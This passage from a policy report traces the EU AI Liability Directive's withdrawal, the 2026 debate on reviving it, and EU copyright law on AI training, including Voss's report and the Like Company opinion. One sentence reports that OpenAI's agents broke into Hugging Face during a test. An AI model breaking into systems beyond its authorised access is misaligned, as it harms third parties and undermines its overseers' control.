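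Voss's draft would have made this an easy case. If the annex had listed delivery robots, she would only have had to show that the robot broke her wrist. If it had not, the court would have presumed that the company was at fault, and the missing updates would have made that presumption hard to rebut. But she would have lost if delivery robots had been unlisted and the company had done everything the draft required.

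Under the AILD, she could have obtained the robot's logs if the robot was a high-risk system under the AI Act. She would have had to show that the company broke its duty to follow the manufacturer's update instructions. The court would have presumed that the breach caused the late braking, but the company could have rebutted this by showing that the updated software made the same mistake.

Under the revised PLD, she can sue the manufacturer without proving anyone's fault, and may be able to use the malfunction as evidence of a defect. But a manufacturer is not responsible for an owner's failure to install an update that would have corrected the problem. Her claim might therefore fail, and she would then have to sue the courier company under national law.

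The PLD does not help a job applicant rejected by recruitment software because of her sex, since neither discrimination nor lost income on its own counts as damage. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* (2024) mentions discrimination as one of the gaps the AILD was supposed to fill. Recruitment software is high-risk under the AI Act, so the AILD would have let her ask a court to order disclosure. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer only once she has facts that suggest discrimination, which may be hard to get without disclosure.

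### How the AILD ended

JURI made Voss rapporteur for the AI Liability Directive, then suspended work on it until the AI Act was finished. It also asked the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) for a further impact assessment. In that assessment, published on 19 September 2024, EPRS recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI models and other software, considered a mixture of strict and fault-based liability, and favoured eventually replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* reports that EPRS also wanted consumers to be able to obtain evidence by showing only that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved.

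JURI's members disagreed about whether common rules were needed when they discussed the proposal on 5 December 2024. They held a hearing on 30 January 2025. On 11 February, the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris the same day. Verfassungsblog (2025) says American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

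IMCO, which had to give an opinion, agreed with the Commission. Its rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski of the ECR, had already said that he rejected the whole text, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* (2025). The committee voted 32 to 15 to call the directive premature and unnecessary and to ask JURI to propose rejecting it. JURI did not have to follow this advice, and Voss had planned a committee vote for January 2026. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

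Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal before the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw proposals but must give reasons and cannot use this power as a veto. But on 3 December 2025, JURI recommended by 20 votes to 2, with 1 abstention, that Parliament not sue, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). The deadline for suing was weeks away.

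The result makes the committee look more united against the AILD than it was. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the result to solid opposition from the centre-right and to progressive members who did not want to harm another lawsuit. In that lawsuit, Parliament was challenging the Commission's withdrawal of a proposed regulation on standard-essential patents, which companies must use to comply with technical standards such as 5G. The Commission had announced both withdrawals in the same work programme.

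Parliament had a stronger case on patents because the plenary had adopted its position on that regulation in February 2024. It had no position on the AILD, JURI had no draft report, and IMCO wanted the proposal rejected. Adding a weaker case might have made the patents case look like a complaint about withdrawals in general. A member who wanted liability rules could therefore reasonably have voted not to sue over the AILD.

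### Was the Commission right to withdraw it?

The Commission's prediction was plausible but largely untested. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which chaired it in the first half of 2025, had wanted to continue them. But IMCO's opinion suggests that Voss would have struggled to find a majority even in Parliament.

Voss called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would create legal uncertainty and benefit large technology companies. His adviser Kai Zenner argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025) that a clear route to compensation would make people trust European AI and so increase demand for it. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) thought that only a few very large American and Chinese companies could handle the legal complexity, and that common rules would cut costs for everyone else. It also cited the €498.3 billion estimate, which is too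 speculative to add much to the argument.

Common rules would probably help smaller companies, but the AILD was unlikely to provide them. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a second study for JURI, compared four options. He expected withdrawal to lead to diverging national laws, and pointed to Germany's legislation on automated driving and a draft AI law in Italy. Yet he thought adopting the AILD unchanged would be even worse. Victims would have to prove too much before they could benefit from the presumption of causality, courts would go back to familiar national rules, and the directive would stand in the way of a better law.

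Bertolini preferred to rewrite the AILD with a uniform fault rule for high-risk systems or, ideally, with strict liability for a single operator. The strict rule is close to Voss's 2020 draft, and Bertolini suggested borrowing that draft's definition of an operator. His view had changed somewhat since his first study, in which he considered risk-based distinctions insufficient and unnecessary. By 2025 the AI Act had at least supplied a legal list of high-risk systems, which Parliament had left blank in its annex.

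Bertolini did not think the revised PLD could replace such a rule. Victims had brought few cases under the old directive and won even fewer. The new one makes proof easier, but liability still depends on the product being unsafe, and producers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold it. The Commission therefore had good reason to drop the 2022 text, but Bertolini's study did not support leaving it without a replacement.

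### The revival debate of 2026

The question of liability came up again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Uuk said such experiments had exposed gaps in the protection of people and European businesses. He named the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and Voss among the members raising the problem.

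The revised Product Liability Directive would not help a European company in Hugging Face's position. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it does not cover a model still in internal testing, because that model is not yet on the market. Benifei pointed out that fines under the AI Act do not compensate the victim. The company would have to prove fault under national law.

The plenary discussed AI governance on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. She said that if a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. But her example supports product liability, which the PLD already provides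 for consumers. The AILD would still have required proof of fault, so reviving it would not make AI companies liable in the same way as charger manufacturers.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet" and that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The centre-right was also divided. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Voss proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing before sale, incident reporting and liability requirements.

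Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised PLD already covered some aspects of liability. The revised PLD did not yet apply to any products at the time.

In November, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), from the liberal group Renew Europe, presented a seminar on gaps in the EU laws that protect children online. The revised PLD may fill one of these gaps, because it covers medically recognised psychological harm. A family would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm, though the new presumptions could help if the court allows them.

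## Copyright and the training of AI, 2019 to 2026

To train an AI model on books, articles and songs, developers usually have to copy them into a dataset, format them and process them during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Copying them without permission is generally illegal unless an exception applies. American developers rely on fair use, while developers in the EU rely on the exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) in the 2019 Copyright Directive, which JURI helped to write.

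### The text and data mining exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining (TDM) as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries, museums and archives copy works for TDM in scientific research if they have lawful access, and contracts cannot override this right. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for TDM for any purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable, for example in robots.txt, a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit.

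The Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the data-mining exception for research. In 2018 JURI, with Voss as rapporteur, added a wider one that member states could choose to adopt. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then made it compulsory, and it became Article 4. Parliament approved the directive in March 2019 by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions. Most of the public dispute was about upload filters and payments to press publishers, so few people outside the field paid attention to data mining.

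Voss now denies that Article 4 was meant for generative AI. In his explanatory statement to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), he wrote that nobody drafted it to allow the mass use of protected works, least of all for products that compete with them. As rapporteur, he knew what the negotiators intended. But courts interpret the text that members adopted, and its definition of text and data mining is broad enough to include finding statistical patterns in billions of sentences. The AI Act also requires developers to respect Article 4 opt-outs, which would make little sense if the article had nothing to do with training. Voss answers that legislators included this requirement without working out the consequences.

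The three-step test gives his side a better argument. Under this rule of international copyright law, an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder. A model that produces background music by subscription may take work from the composers whose recordings it was trained on. In a case the collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court also held in November 2025 that the exception did not cover song lyrics a model had memorised.

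Courts have also disagreed about what counts as an opt-out. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* contrasts a reading from Hamburg, in which the opt-out is addressed to people, with one from Amsterdam, in which it is addressed to machines. On the Amsterdam reading, a publisher who forbids mining in ordinary terms of use may not have opted out.

### Séjourné's report on patents and authorship

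Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal who later became a vice-president of the Commission, wrote JURI's 2020 report on intellectual property and AI. Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 612 votes to 66, with 19 abstentions. Few people had used a generative model at the time, and the report was mostly about who owns what AI produces.

On patents, members recalled that nobody can patent a mathematical method as such, only a technical invention that uses one. An applicant must also describe the technology fully, which the members thought could be difficult when a system's reasoning is very complex.

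The committee's members distinguished work that a person makes with the help of AI from work that AI produces autonomously. Existing law covers the person who uses AI as a tool. Members said that autonomous works "might not" qualify for copyright, because originality is linked to a natural person. But they wanted to encourage investment by protecting technical creations generated by AI. They did not explain who the inventor would be, although the European Patent Office had recently refused two applications that named an AI system as inventor.

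The report mentioned training only briefly. Members said that any rights in AI-generated works should belong only to a person or company that had created them lawfully and had permission to use any protected material, unless an exception applied.

### The AI Act's duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, using the AI Office's template. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

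According to recital 106, the copyright policy should also cover training outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage by training where the rules are laxer. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital applies this to the policy but not to the summary. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points to a further weakness, because recitals help to interpret a law but lack the force of its articles, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad.

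The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- draw up a copyright policy and apply it;
- copy only lawfully accessible content, without getting around paywalls or crawling known pirate sites;
- follow robots.txt and other common opt-out signals;
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works;
- appoint a contact for complaints from rights holders.

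Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In the Commission's template, also from July 2025, providers list their main datasets and the web domains from which they took most content. A novelist can therefore learn that a company crawled a certain website, but usually not whether it copied her book.

In their 2026 report, JURI's members welcomed the direction of the code's copyright chapter but noted "remaining shortcomings". They asked the AI Office to enforce it robustly and wanted signatories to handle complaints within a fixed time. Voss was harsher about the training summary, which he called completely inadequate because it is a summary. His complaint is really about the AI Act, since Parliament and the Council chose the word "summary" and a template could hardly require a full inventory.

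### The 2025 study for the committee

Nicola Lucchi, a law scholar in Barcelona, completed the study *Generative AI and Copyright* for JURI in July 2025. Lucchi argued that the text and data mining (TDM) exceptions fit generative AI badly. A researcher who mines newspapers to count mentions of inflation wants information about the articles, whereas a generative model learns from how authors express themselves and can then produce text or images that compete with their work.

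Lucchi therefore called for standard opt-outs, more transparency about training data and licensing that pays authors fairly. She also recommended that the law treat a model's inputs separately from its outputs and that works made entirely by AI remain unprotected. Most of these recommendations reappear in Voss's report. The mismatch is a good reason to amend Article 4, but it does not show that companies relying on the article broke the law.

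### How the 2026 proposals would work

Voss's report is an own-initiative report, so Article 225 does not oblige the Commission to justify a refusal. Most of the report's mechanisms concern proof and payment. They would apply, for example, if a novelist in Lisbon suspected that an American company had trained a chatbot on her book without a licence.

Copyright holders first need to know whether their works were used to train AI. In recital Y, members call for an itemised list of every protected work used in training, and say that merely naming the works reveals no trade secret. Paragraph 12, which contains the request itself, is more cautious and does not mention a list. In it, members ask for transparency and "source documentation", possibly through the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), with due account of trade secrets. They also ask for crawlers to identify themselves to websites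 and for companies to keep detailed crawling records.

A complete list of the copyrighted works used in training would be difficult to compile. Copyright arises without registration, so it covers blog posts and holiday photographs as well as novels, and often nobody knows who owns the rights. Companies could more easily list the web addresses they had crawled, but this would not help a novelist whose book was in a pirated collection with an uninformative name.

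If the company did not fully comply with the transparency rules, paragraph 24 would create a rebuttable presumption that it had used her book. The company would then have to show that it had not, for instance by searching its training data. If she won, it would also pay her reasonable legal costs. This would give the company a strong incentive to keep records. But the presumption covers only use, not infringement, so she would still lose if Article 4 allowed the company to copy the book.

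A rights holder could prevent future use of her work by entering her refusal in a register. Paragraph 10 proposes that EUIPO manage a list of opt-outs in a few standard formats, although it only asks the Commission to assess whether such tools are necessary and feasible. Voss's explanatory statement went further: only works with a machine-readable opt-out or an entry in the register would be protected. Members insisted that a new system must not override refusals that rights holders had already expressed.

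For authors who might prefer to be paid, members wanted voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individuals and small companies and supported by EUIPO. Rights holders could still refuse or set their price. Voss himself doubted that a licensing market would include every rights holder, because developers do not need every publisher's content and can ignore those with little bargaining power. Collective licences would help these publishers only if developers wanted the whole catalogue.

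Paragraph 16 is relevant because the company trained its model in California. Members wanted EU copyright law to apply to every model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and wanted models that did not comply barred from sale. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that this is difficult because copyright law is territorial, so the law of the place where copying happens generally governs it. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports his view that recital 106 creates more confusion than clarity.

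Members answered that courts and authorities should "construe" territoriality differently. A new condition for selling models in the EU would be easier to defend than that reinterpretation, since the Union already sets such conditions for products made elsewhere. The condition would let a regulator keep the chatbot off the market, but would not necessarily entitle the novelist to damages for copying in California.

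Under paragraph 25, content made entirely by AI that does not meet the criteria for copyright should remain unprotected, and its public-domain status should be clear. This is firmer than the "might not" used in 2020. Members did not say how much a person must contribute for a work to qualify for copyright.

### Where the 5 to 7% fee came from

In his explanatory statement, Voss proposed that companies pay a flat fee of 5 to 7% of their global turnover until the EU had a permanent system. Some summaries attribute this proposal to the report itself, but members do not vote on the explanatory statement. Voss did not say whether revenue unrelated to AI would count, which matters a great deal for a company like Google.

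His draft of June 2025 called for an immediate obligation to pay. The final paragraph 21 only asks the Commission to examine whether past uses can be paid for immediately, fairly and proportionately. It still contains the words "such an obligation", although the obligation itself was removed.

Members also opposed any global licence that would let companies train their models for a flat-rate payment. A fee for past use differs slightly from such a licence because it would not permit future training. But members said that payment must reflect the value of the content and result from negotiation, which rules out a single percentage for everyone.

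### The votes and the arguments around them

JURI adopted the report on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. The Socialists, liberals, Greens and Left voted for it, along with six of the seven EPP members and one ECR member. In the European Parliament's *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*, Voss said that generative AI "must not operate outside the rule of law". The plenary adopted the text on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026). Lacourt's summary of the adopted text includes the requests on licensing, past use and AI-made output.

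Voss listed the lobbyists who had given him input, among them Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney on one side and GEMA, Universal Music and Axel Springer on the other.

Creators argue that companies took their work without asking and now sell a cheaper substitute for it. Later in 2026 the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations surveyed its members, which collect fees for authors and publishers. Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten respondents agreed that generative AI had already reduced earnings. The respondents have an interest in that answer because they want licensing fees, and their agreement does not measure how much anyone lost.

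The technology industry argues that Article 4 already permits training and that authors who object can opt out. Companies also warn that item-by-item disclosure and applying EU rules to training done abroad would make them launch products later in Europe or not at all. This warning is hard to test in advance, but the practical objection to item-by-item disclosure is sound.

COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, has argued since 2023 that Article 4 is a reasonable compromise if opt-outs work and developers are more open about their data. It worries that stronger exclusive rights would also restrict researchers and the public. Its position is compatible with the register and paragraph 25 but hard to reconcile with a general duty to obtain permission. In paragraph 4, members tried to address part of the concern by asking the Commission not to let new rules restrict research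 and education.

### The opinion in *Like Company v Google*

When Parliament voted, the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject came from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that accused Google of using its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. The publisher relied on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

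*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the example of an article about a singer called Kozsó, who hoped to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and he did not consider training an online use of a press publication. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had already urged the court to be cautious because the facts were unclear.

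Szpunar discussed training anyway, and took the view that Article 4 generally allows it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) finds that the three-step test does not require a different reading. According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or get around technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs. Robots.txt is enough to opt out, and a reservation in a website's terms of use may be too if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

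This contradicts Voss's view of Article 4. If the judges agree with Szpunar, the presumption in paragraph 24 will help authors much less than it seems to. The novelist could establish that the company had used her book and still lose, unless she had opted out or the copy came from a pirate site. The register would then protect her better than the presumption. But Szpunar called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar whose work he cites, told Stockholm University that he had warned against drawing overly broad conclusions from his opinion.

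He was less favourable to Google on retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches current web pages and uses them to write its answer. Publishers do not consent to this by leaving their articles open to readers. A chatbot may infringe their right if it gets past a paywall or a block on crawlers, or if its answer copies an article's form of expression so recognisably that users no longer need the original, though facts remain free to use. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures to prevent it.

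Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) emphasised the risk to the company, but Rijo reports that the adviser, Szpunar, thought the chatbot's answer about dolphins did not appear to meet his test.

In paragraph 6, Parliament went much further and asked that chatbots not use press publishers' content for retrieval without their express consent, even if the answer contained only facts in new words. That would require new legislation, and members asked the Commission to explore wider rights for the press.

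Szpunar noted that Google uses the same crawlers for its chatbot and its search engine, which supports the concern about bargaining power. He still thought that publishers were in a strong position because chatbots need their articles. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, replies that because the crawlers are shared, a publisher that blocks them may lose the readers who arrive through search, while Google can turn to another publisher. A right to refuse then gives publishers little bargaining power, which makes collective licensing more attractive.

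Szpunar concluded that the press publishers' right can apply to retrieval without breaching the territorial principle. He discussed training outside the EU only among the hypothetical questions, so his opinion gives only weak support to either side of the argument about paragraph 16.

In a separate opinion of 19 November on Belgian law, he accepted that a state may supervise negotiations between publishers and online services and make the services supply the information needed to set a price. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026) adds that the information must be limited to what is necessary and that publishers must keep it confidential. Both sides must also remain free not to sign. Disclosure through EUIPO would be easier to reconcile with these limits than a public list of every work, although the case is not about AI training.

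### The Commission's review

The 2019 directive requires the Commission to review it, but no earlier than June 2026. In paragraph 15, Parliament asked for an urgent assessment of AI training before that review began, "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". That wording seems inconsistent with paragraph 2, in which members call current copyright law insufficient and ask for an additional legal framework.

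The Commission opened a consultation in September 2026 and had not proposed any change to Article 4 by early December. The judges in *Like Company* are deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment. If they follow Szpunar and leave the training questions unanswered, the Commission will have to decide whether to change Article 4 without a ruling on what the article already allows.
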